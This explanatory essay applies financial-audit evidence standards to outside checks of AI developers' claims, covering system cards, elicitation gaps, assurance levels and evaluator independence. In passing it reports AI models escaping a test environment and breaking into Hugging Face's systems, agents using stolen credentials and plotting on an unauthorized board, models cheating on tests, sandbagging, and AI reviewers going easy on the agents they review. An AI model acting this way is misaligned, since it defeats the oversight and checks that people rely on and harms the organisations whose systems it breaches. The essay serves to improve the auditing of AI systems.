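# Reliability of developer-generated and auditor-generated evidence about AI systems

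## What audit evidence is and why its source matters

Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, whether it supports or contradicts the claim being audited. Financial auditors follow written rules on how much evidence they need and which sources are more reliable. The same questions arise when an outsider judges an AI company's claims about its model, and these rules are a starting point for answering them.

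On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model and that includes the developer's own test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, "In AI Self-Improvement, Astra does not reach our High threshold." Self-improvement here means the ability to do AI research and so speed up the making of better AI. High is the level just below Critical in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm.

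That line is based on five tests that OpenAI ran itself. In one, Astra had to fix 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It scored 78.05%, below the threshold that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The other four tests covered writing low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model through further training, and data-science competitions. OpenAI also published results from two outside testers, SecureBio and Irregular, for biology and cybersecurity, but it published no outside results for self-improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates the autonomous abilities of AI models, lists its model reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. On November 20, 2026, that list had an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier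 OpenAI model, but none for Astra. This does not prove that nobody outside OpenAI tested Astra.

The developer, here OpenAI, built the model and made the claim. An auditor examines the claim from outside. A reader deciding whether to believe it, such as a regulator or a company considering buying the model, relies on the auditor's conclusion because they cannot examine the model's records. Readers cannot check a test log by argument, but they can dispute a system card that way. For example, one reader's critique, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, ranks OpenAI's claims by credibility and judges some unjustified, including a claim that Astra cannot hide messages in innocent-looking text.

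A developer has reasons to report favorable results, but it also knows best how to get full performance out of its own model. According to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders and have better access to the relevant material. In March 2024, NTIA considered internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones.

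An evaluation is a test of a model, and its result is a measurement, such as how many bugs Astra fixed under given conditions. An audit is a judgement on a claim. The auditor may base that judgement on evaluations run by the developer or by the auditor, along with documents, logs and staff answers. An outside organisation can therefore evaluate a model without auditing anything, and an auditor could in principle find fault with a claim without running the model.

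### Terms from model testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the 72 machine-learning problems in one of OpenAI's five tests. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time and spending. Harness settings can change a score considerably. In its test of improving an existing model, OpenAI gave Astra one graphics processor, internet access and five hours, half the time allowed in the full version of the benchmark. A transcript is the record of one model run, including its messages, reasoning and tool calls.

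Elicitation is getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model showed in a test and the ability it would have shown with better elicitation.

Auditors get different degrees of access, and more access lets them establish more. With black-box access, they can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds either limited fine-tuning (a little extra training) or some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs or some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). With white-box access, auditors can inspect and modify the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), activations and gradients (how a small change in each weight would change the result).

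### Enough evidence, and good enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for US auditors of listed companies, gives its rules on evidence in *AS 1105*. The international counterpart is ISA 500, and the British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, publishes a national edition, *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020). Both standards cover audits of company accounts, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and nobody has to follow them when judging a system card.

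The PCAOB requires auditors to base their opinions on "sufficient appropriate audit evidence." Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a wrong statement is higher, and less when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, which must be both relevant and reliable.

The 41 bugs show the difference between the quantity and quality of evidence. If each bug counts once, 78.05% is 32 out of 41. If the bugs are a random sample of their kind, a standard 95% interval for Astra's underlying success rate runs from about 63% to 88%. Ten times as many bugs with the same success rate would narrow that to roughly 74% to 82%. But if the harness limited the model's performance, the larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Under the PCAOB's rule, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor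 quality. Evidence of a different type can help, and the FRC notes that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually.

Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim. According to the PCAOB, it depends on the procedure's timing, the level of detail in the information, and the procedure's design, including whether it tests for overstatement or understatement. This last distinction matters a great deal for AI. The FRC illustrates it with a company's debts to its suppliers. An auditor can test the recorded debts to find any the company does not owe. The list does not show debts the company left out, so an auditor looking for those has to examine unpaid invoices and later payments.

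The main concern with a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold is that the tests may understate what the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give a lower bound on Astra's capabilities, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more. A lower bound above the threshold would show that the model exceeds it, but one below the threshold leaves the question open until someone shows how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's capabilities and how much the score changed with more effort.

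The biology tests in the same card show how much this can matter. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge and set the warning mark at 80%, the expert baseline. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra's true ability presumably lies between the two. To its credit, OpenAI published both figures and used the higher, more cautious one, but a reader who saw only the raw score would have concluded that Astra was below the warning mark.

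### Which sources deserve more trust

The PCAOB says the reliability of audit evidence depends on its nature and source and on the circumstances in which the auditor obtains it. It gives four general rules.

Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources only. The FRC warns that information from an independent source may be unreliable if the source is not knowledgeable. This problem is common in AI because the people who know a new model best work for its developer. Lack of time can also make independent evidence less reliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra for abilities that could help it evade monitoring, OpenAI published the results with the institute's caveats that it had little testing time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps. When a third party attaches limitations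 like these, the PCAOB expects the auditor to evaluate how they affect the reliability of the evidence.

Company information is more reliable when the company's controls over it work. A control is a routine for preventing or catching errors, such as having a second person check a test's settings before it runs. Even when the controls work, an auditor who uses company-produced information has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. The same rule covers information that a company receives from outside and passes on in electronic form. System cards closely fit this description. For example, readers of the Astra card get SecureBio's and Irregular's findings through OpenAI. Under the PCAOB's approach, an auditor would find out how the developer received and handled such findings, then check whether they had been changed or test the controls that should prevent changes.

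Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The FRC gives the example of watching a control operate rather than asking whether it does. The equivalent for a model is running the test rather than hearing about the run from somebody who was there.

Originals are more reliable than copies, and a copy's reliability depends on the controls over the copying. This rule applies less well to AI transcripts, which are computer files from the start, so an exact duplicate loses nothing. It is more useful to distinguish the complete file from what people later make from it, such as an export with missing fields, a summary, or a percentage in a table.

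The FRC adds that documents are more reliable than oral statements, so minutes written at a meeting are better evidence than a later recollection of it. It also calls all these rules generalisations with important exceptions. An auditor who ranked evidence by source alone would sometimes be wrong to trust a hurried outside test over a careful internal one.

### How an auditor gathers evidence

Five procedures carry over to AI with little change.

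| Procedure | What the auditor does | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people, inside or outside the company | Asks engineers which prompts and tools they tried before they settled on a score |
| Inspection | Examines records or documents | Reads the transcripts of the 41 bug-fixing runs |
| Observation | Watches others carry out a process | Sits with staff while they set up and score a test |
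| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Counts the fixed bugs and divides by 41 |
| Reperformance | Independently repeats a procedure that the company first carried out | Runs the same benchmark again on the same model |

The PCAOB also lists confirmation and analytical procedures. Confirmation is a written answer that a third party sends directly to the auditor, such as SecureBio's own statement of its results. In analytical procedures, the auditor looks for inconsistent figures, such as a model's score rising sharply on one coding test but staying flat on a very similar one.

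These procedures catch different errors. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the health benchmark HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original runs. Recalculation could easily have missed this error, since the arithmetic can be correct even when a run is misconfigured. Reperformance with a correct setup would have produced a different score. In a protein test, Astra had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, and was not supposed to know that only one would. OpenAI's staff read transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a software variable whose name contained "single_true". Only inspection finds this kind of problem, which is part of the reason OpenAI is retiring the test.

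Observation is a limited form of evidence because, as the PCAOB notes, people may perform a process differently when someone is watching. With AI systems, the model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which researchers call test awareness.

Inquiry takes the least effort of any audit procedure, and it is often the easiest one for an auditor with little access to use. The PCAOB holds that inquiry of company staff does not, by itself, provide enough evidence to conclude that a control works or to reduce the risk of error on an important claim to an acceptable level. According to the FRC, inquiry may well produce evidence that something is wrong, but ordinarily cannot establish that nothing is wrong. An engineer's admission to having skipped the long runs is therefore valuable evidence, while an engineer's claim that the team tried everything is a lead to check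 against the harness settings, transcripts and spending records. For an outsider, OpenAI's statement in the system card that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods" has about the same value as the engineer's claim. A refusal to answer is also evidence, since the FRC treats management's refusal to give a requested statement as audit evidence.

### Where the standards stand

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. It took comments on an earlier draft, IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence*, until April 2023. On August 5, 2026, IAASB (2026) published a new draft alongside revisions of two related standards, with comments due by December 15, 2026. The new draft would change the definition of audit evidence to suit digital records and strengthen the requirements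 for judging relevance and reliability. The board chose to write principles instead of rules for particular technologies. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), updated in October, still lists the text as a proposal, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), as of March, has the final standard due in the fourth quarter of 2027. The existing ISA 500 applies until then.

The PCAOB adopted amendments to the US standard more recently, in June 2024. They include the paragraph on outside information that a company passes on to its auditor. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the amendments were to apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, subject to approval by the SEC, the US securities regulator. They deal with auditors' use of software to analyse electronic records, and the PCAOB expressly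 left artificial intelligence out of their scope. In June 2026 the IAASB, the international board, discussed adding "AI and cybersecurity assurance" to the catalogue of technology matters it tracks.

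## Sorting evidence about an AI system by who produced it

An auditor starts by writing down one claim and listing every item of evidence for or against it. For OpenAI's claim that Astra falls below the High threshold for self-improvement, the list would begin with the five test scores in the system card. The auditor would then add any material OpenAI agrees to share, such as transcripts and internal reports, and any evidence from the auditor's own tests of the model.

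The labels "developer-generated" and "auditor-generated" are too coarse for grading these items, because different people may design a test, run it, score its output, and choose which results to show. An auditor who reruns a developer's benchmark still relies on the developer's design. So the auditor notes who did each of these jobs before grading an item.

Choosing which results to publish is the easiest job to overlook. A developer could run ten tests properly and publish the six that look best, and checking those six would not reveal the other four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

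The table below lists evidence from weakest to strongest. A red team is a group that attacks a model to find its flaws. An API (application programming interface) lets outside programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Evidence | Who designed it | Who ran it | Who scored it | Who selected it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement | Developer | Developer | Developer, from memory | The person speaking | Poor memory, loyalty, or a belief that the team tried harder than it did |
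| System card score | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Weak elicitation, a misconfigured run, or bad results left out |
| Internal red-team report | Developer's red team | Red team | Red team | Red team and its managers | Too little time, or editing that softened the findings |
| Raw transcripts | Developer | Developer | Developer first, then the auditor | Developer, unless the auditor draws the sample | Missing runs, or a harness that held the model back |
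| Developer's test, rerun by the auditor | Developer | Auditor | Auditor, by the developer's rule | Auditor | The rerun repeats any flaw in the design |
| Auditor's test through the API | Auditor | Auditor, on the developer's servers | Auditor | Auditor | A different version or hidden settings, refusals, or weak elicitation |
| Auditor's test on weights the auditor holds | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Weak elicitation, or weights that differ from the model in use |

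This ranking assumes that the items are otherwise equally good, which they seldom are. The internal red-team report ranks above the system card partly because staff wrote it for colleagues rather than the public. NTIA noted that pressure to be open with outsiders may work against rigorous self-examination, so the internal report may be franker. Raw transcripts rank above both because the auditor can score them itself.

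The bottom row is rare for the strongest closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) found in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators of frontier models have typically worked through an API. So the best evidence an auditor can usually get about a closed model depends on the developer's servers.

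### Where the accounting ranking fits badly

Auditors can check a company's cash by asking its bank, which sends them the balance directly. This is good evidence because the bank is independent, keeps its own records and owes the money. No outsider holds a comparable record of what a model can do. SecureBio could confirm what it found when it tested Astra, but that would be the result of only one test.

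Only the developer knows some of the facts an auditor most needs. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it listed the key assumptions behind its risk assessment next to OpenAI's supporting assertions, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. METR ran these tests itself, but its conclusions rested partly on statements from OpenAI staff, the weakest evidence in the table. An auditor in this position should list each statement separately, because one false statement could invalidate a test that the auditor ran correctly. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning gave METR a partial check, helping it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming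 on purpose.

The rule that direct evidence is more reliable than indirect evidence is also harder to apply to AI systems. An auditor who queries a model through an API sees what the developer's servers send back, but cannot see which version, hidden instructions or filters produced it, whereas an auditor counting stock in a warehouse can see the stock itself.

Going on site does not always solve this. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. METR (2026) also reported that its datasets had missed some of the attack-related activity.

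The identity of the tester can also change the result. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which the nonprofit AI lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but a model that took the user for an employee of an AI lab tended to reason at greater length and more critically, and to give more cautious answers. A developer and an auditor could therefore run the same test and honestly report different scores.

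The accounting rule favors sources that are both knowledgeable and independent, such as banks. With a new AI model, a source usually has one quality without the other. The PCAOB addresses a similar problem in its rule on using the work of specialists whom a company employs or hires. The auditor assesses the specialist's knowledge and, separately, the company's ability to affect the specialist's judgement, and needs more persuasive evidence as that influence grows or the specialist's knowledge shrinks. The rule excludes information technology specialists even in a financial audit, but rating knowledge and independence separately is useful for AI evidence too. A developer's security team would rate high on knowledge and low on independence, while a small outside tester might rate the reverse.

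An independent tester still has to make judgement calls, and these can matter more than independence does. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated in METR's June 2026 test. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, though METR does not consider its test reliable in that higher range. An auditor who saw only one of these figures would be badly informed, even though it came from an independent source.

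Finally, the auditor may have to read the evidence with the developer's own model. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they gave much of the reading to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 on API credits. METR warned that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In an example from Semafor, one AI analyst failed to clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board," which was an unauthorized message board where the agents were plotting with one another.

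Hall and Thompson also measured how well AI reviewers do on transcripts that humans had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding ability). Reviewers with these rates are more useful for estimating how common a problem is than for finding every case. If 10 transcripts in 1,000 contained sandbagging, such a reviewer would flag 8 of them, along with about 50 that contained none, and would miss 2. Hall and Thompson have not yet tested whether a model is more lenient when reviewing other models from the same company. Until someone does, an auditor can reduce that risk by using a reviewer from a different developer and having people read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

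### A scale for the whole audit

The table grades individual pieces of evidence, while Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for whole audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

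| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
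| AAL-2, moderate | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
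| AAL-4, very high | That the cryptography is sound and no unknown evasion technique is in use | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor runs private tests through an API, does some red-teaming, and reads written statements from the company. An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own evaluations, interviews staff across several functions, and checks that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor still reads the company's documents but bases the conclusions mainly on direct evidence. AAL-3 adds white-box access to all models and the authority to examine any part of the company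 over several years. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification. The auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat, so they check the hardware itself and make unannounced inspections.

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures. The Hugging Face investigation gives some reason to think they are too low, since its API bill alone fell within the range estimated for a whole AAL-1 audit. However, investigating one incident with enormous logs is a different job from testing a single system.

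### Whether anyone has used the scale

No audit published in 2026 appears to carry one of these grades, though in January Brundage and colleagues classified some very recent assessments by other people as already at AAL-1.

The year's main outside assessments are hard to place on the AAL scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR looked at how the companies use AI agents internally, which is broader than an AAL-1 audit of a single system, but its assessment window was one month and AAL-2 requires several. The on-site work was shorter. It included the six days at OpenAI and three weeks that one METR employee spent attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. On this evidence, AAL-2 has not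 arrived on the schedule Brundage and colleagues forecast.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Those auditors could state an assurance level in their first reports, which would let readers compare the reports.

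Few responses to the scheme have been published. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes its scope at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive in the existing literature. Charnock and colleagues object that Brundage and colleagues, like others who recommend borrowing on-site reviews from older industries, do not explain what such assessments of AI companies should involve in practice.

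*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also has four ratings, and the lowest means that the auditor had inadequate access. If the auditor cannot rate even one subcategory for lack of access, the whole system gets that rating. Under the AAL scheme, an auditor with little access can still publish a favorable conclusion labeled "limited assurance", and a buyer who skips the label will notice only the favorable part. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it still adds something to a company's assessment of itself. The 2026 paper's rule, however, gives the same rating to a developer that withheld one minor record and to one that withheld everything.

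Auditors at the upper levels may grow too close to the company they audit. Krywko quotes two critics of a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors with a desk and a badge will befriend the staff and find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls the setup a recipe for "cultural capture". The same objection applies to AAL-3, whose lead auditor stays for years. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company pay for AAL-3 audits and that an oversight body inspect them, but those safeguards do less about friendship than about money and supervision. Chiodo also argues that without access to people, a million documents are no more use to an auditor than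 none, which is a reason to rate an AAL-1 audit lower if it includes few interviews.

The scale may also combine too much in one number. Access, duration, independence and the range of systems covered all increase together from level to level, but a real audit can be strong on one and weak on another, as METR's pilot was. An auditor who states a level should therefore also report each of the four separately.

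### Grading five items for one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a simulated company network and copy a protected file without human help. The attack has eight steps. The auditor has five pieces of evidence, all invented for this example.

A security engineer tells the auditor that the team tried hard and that the model never got past step three. This statement is weak evidence, but the auditor can infer from it that records of those runs should exist.

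The system card reports no successes in 20 attempts. Even if that count is right, it is also weak support for the word "cannot". A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time, and an attacker who made 20 attempts with it would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer's internal red-team report describes two weeks of testing by experts on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The model reached step six with hints from the experts, which makes the result less relevant to a claim about a model working alone. But the finding goes against the developer's interest, so the auditor has little reason to suspect that the red team exaggerated it. It is moderately strong evidence against the claim, and it fits poorly with the engineer's account.

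The developer also hands over ten transcripts it chose. In four of them, the model was still making progress when it ran out of time. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who examines specially selected items cannot project the results to the rest, so these four cannot show how often the time limit mattered across all 20 attempts. They are still strong evidence that the limit cut some attempts short, so the score in the system card may understate the model's ability.

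Finally, the auditor runs the attack 30 times through the API. The model never succeeds, and in 12 of the runs it refuses to start. This is the best item on the list by source, but it supports the claim only moderately. The 12 refusals show that a safeguard worked and leave unknown whether the model could carry out the attack. The other 18 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence, and the auditor may have been worse than the developer at getting the model to perform at its best.

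This evidence shows only that the model did not complete the attack in 50 attempts under the stated settings, and that 12 of those attempts were refusals. The auditor cannot conclude from it that the model is incapable of the attack. The sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1 is similarly limited: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." To test the stronger claim, the auditor would ask to rerun the developer's test with a longer time limit on the version that does not refuse. One unaided success would disprove the claim that the model cannot complete the attack, whoever ran the test.

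## Agreeing the terms: payment, scope, publication and law

The developer can refuse the rerun that the auditor in the last example wanted. Unless a law provides otherwise, an outside auditor works under an agreement with the company. The two sides have to settle who chooses the auditor, who pays, which questions the audit covers, how long it lasts and who can make cuts to the report. These terms can make the evidence weak even if the auditor does everything right.

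A regulator or buyer can apply the PCAOB's rule on restricted third-party evidence to an outside report on an AI model, and read the report's terms before its findings.

### Who chooses the auditor

So far the developer has usually chosen the tester, which can bias the evidence even when everyone is honest. Suppose three testers would measure the same model's success rate on a dangerous task at 35%, 50% and 60% because they differ in how well they elicit its abilities. A developer that knew their track records could hire the first, and every sentence in the report would be true. Nobody has published evidence that a developer has done this, but readers cannot rule it out when the developer alone chooses the tester.

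The pool of candidate evaluators is small, and critics doubt that it is independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, has twelve members. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of them grew out of the same effective altruism funding and have people in common. For example, one METR board member was also a founding advisor at Transluce. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's staff would probably have to step aside if the rules for financial auditors applied to them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic could end its access.

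METR itself reported these ties. Their existence does not show that they have softened its findings, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic's public wording at least once in its published work on the company.

Rival developers could test each other's models instead. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, called for this in September 2026. Rivals know how to get full performance out of a model and have no reason to flatter a competitor. But they have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's model, and developers guard their secrets from rivals above all.

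### Who pays

METR refuses cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free tokens for using their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are not meaningfully different from money. But testing a model requires tokens, and they can be expensive: the Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of API credits. A company that supplies tokens for tests of its own model is arguably giving the evaluator access rather than paying a fee. However, METR also uses donated tokens for research and engineering, and those look more like a gift. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many tokens each company gives and how many it uses to test that company's models.

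Grants can also create ties to AI developers. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but admits being unable to prove it.

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it considers pooled or government funding better.

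On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories. Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The signatories want these evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to its corporate clients. A fixed fee would formally meet the second condition, but the findings may still affect whether the company renews the contract.

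Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. US law tries to limit it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent board members hires the auditor, the lead partner must leave the engagement after five years, and the audit firm cannot also sell the client services such as bookkeeping. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms. AI evaluators have no equivalent protections, so a payment that would be unremarkable in an accounting audit deserves more suspicion in an AI evaluation.

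A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, started by their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would stop an evaluator from depending on one client, but the whole field would still depend on a few companies, so it would matter a great deal who handed out the money.

### Which questions, and how much time

An auditor limited to the developer's questions can produce accurate evidence about the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can confirm the developer's results, add methods independent of the developer's, and supply expertise the developer lacks. Especially in the last case, the developer may decide where it needs help and may not think to ask about its blind spots.

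In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of the developer's own safety claims and publish the results. This ties every test to something the company has committed itself to, and makes it harder for either side to drift into tests that prove nothing. But a company can avoid scrutiny by claiming less, so the forum asks in its letter for a wider scope, including incidents that caused real harm and the company's training, deployment and oversight practices.

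METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had the narrower kind of scope, covering only the section on the risk from models automating AI research. METR (2026) also handled changes well by publishing both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions to the report. An appendix described how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what had changed after the company responded.

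Time limits weaken a finding that a model cannot do something dangerous far more than a finding that it can, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. If a test takes a day to run and another to read the results, an auditor on a six-day visit can run it three times, which leaves two chances to improve them after seeing the model fail. A developer's team may have spent months on the same model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

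Embedding evaluators in the company partly addresses this, because they can watch a model change during training and talk to the staff who built it. They also see far more of the company's secrets, which started the argument over publication.

### Who controls the report

In its early days, METR had no right to publish. It worked on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, and *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations that should not count as audits.

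By September 2026 the leading companies were instead promising evaluators freedom to publish. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The forum's letter asked for the same freedom and for disclosure of the access and terms each evaluator gets. David Duvenaud, a signatory who once led a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, said in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that evaluators also need protection from retaliation.

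On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account of the talks relies on unnamed people familiar with them. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

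Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but conceded that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large.

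The companies' main worry is that embedded staff will carry trade secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic also argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. These concerns are reasonable. An evaluator who sees how a model was trained could save a rival months of work, even without copying any files.

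METR's security practices partly address this concern. METR (2026) reported in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved receive details of unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. The policy mainly guards against leaks in conversation and computer systems, and does less about a researcher who leaves for a rival. A waiting period before such a move would address that worry more directly.

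The proposed protections would also weaken the evidence in some ways. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a company observer is present. Barring evaluators from working at two labs would make comparisons harder and strain a small field. METR's pilot this spring, for example, covered four companies in the same month.

Evaluators' more basic objection is that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings who spoke to Reuters. If a new training method makes a model both stronger and harder to control, the evaluator cannot explain the danger without describing the method. A rule that protects only trade secrets can therefore remove the most important evidence, even if the company applies it in good faith.

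The main arrangements differ in what a reader can make of a report that contains no bad news.

| Who controls the text | Where it has come up | What a reader can conclude if there is no bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor may publish nothing | METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Nothing |
| The company approves the whole report | Anthropic's terms for new evaluators, as it described them to Reuters | Very little, because the company could have blocked or softened it |
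| The company can redact, and the auditor can disclose that it did | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | The conclusion is the auditor's own, but the reader may not be able to check the evidence |
| The auditor decides everything | The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, read strictly | The auditor found nothing serious, or did not look in the right place |

### What happened next

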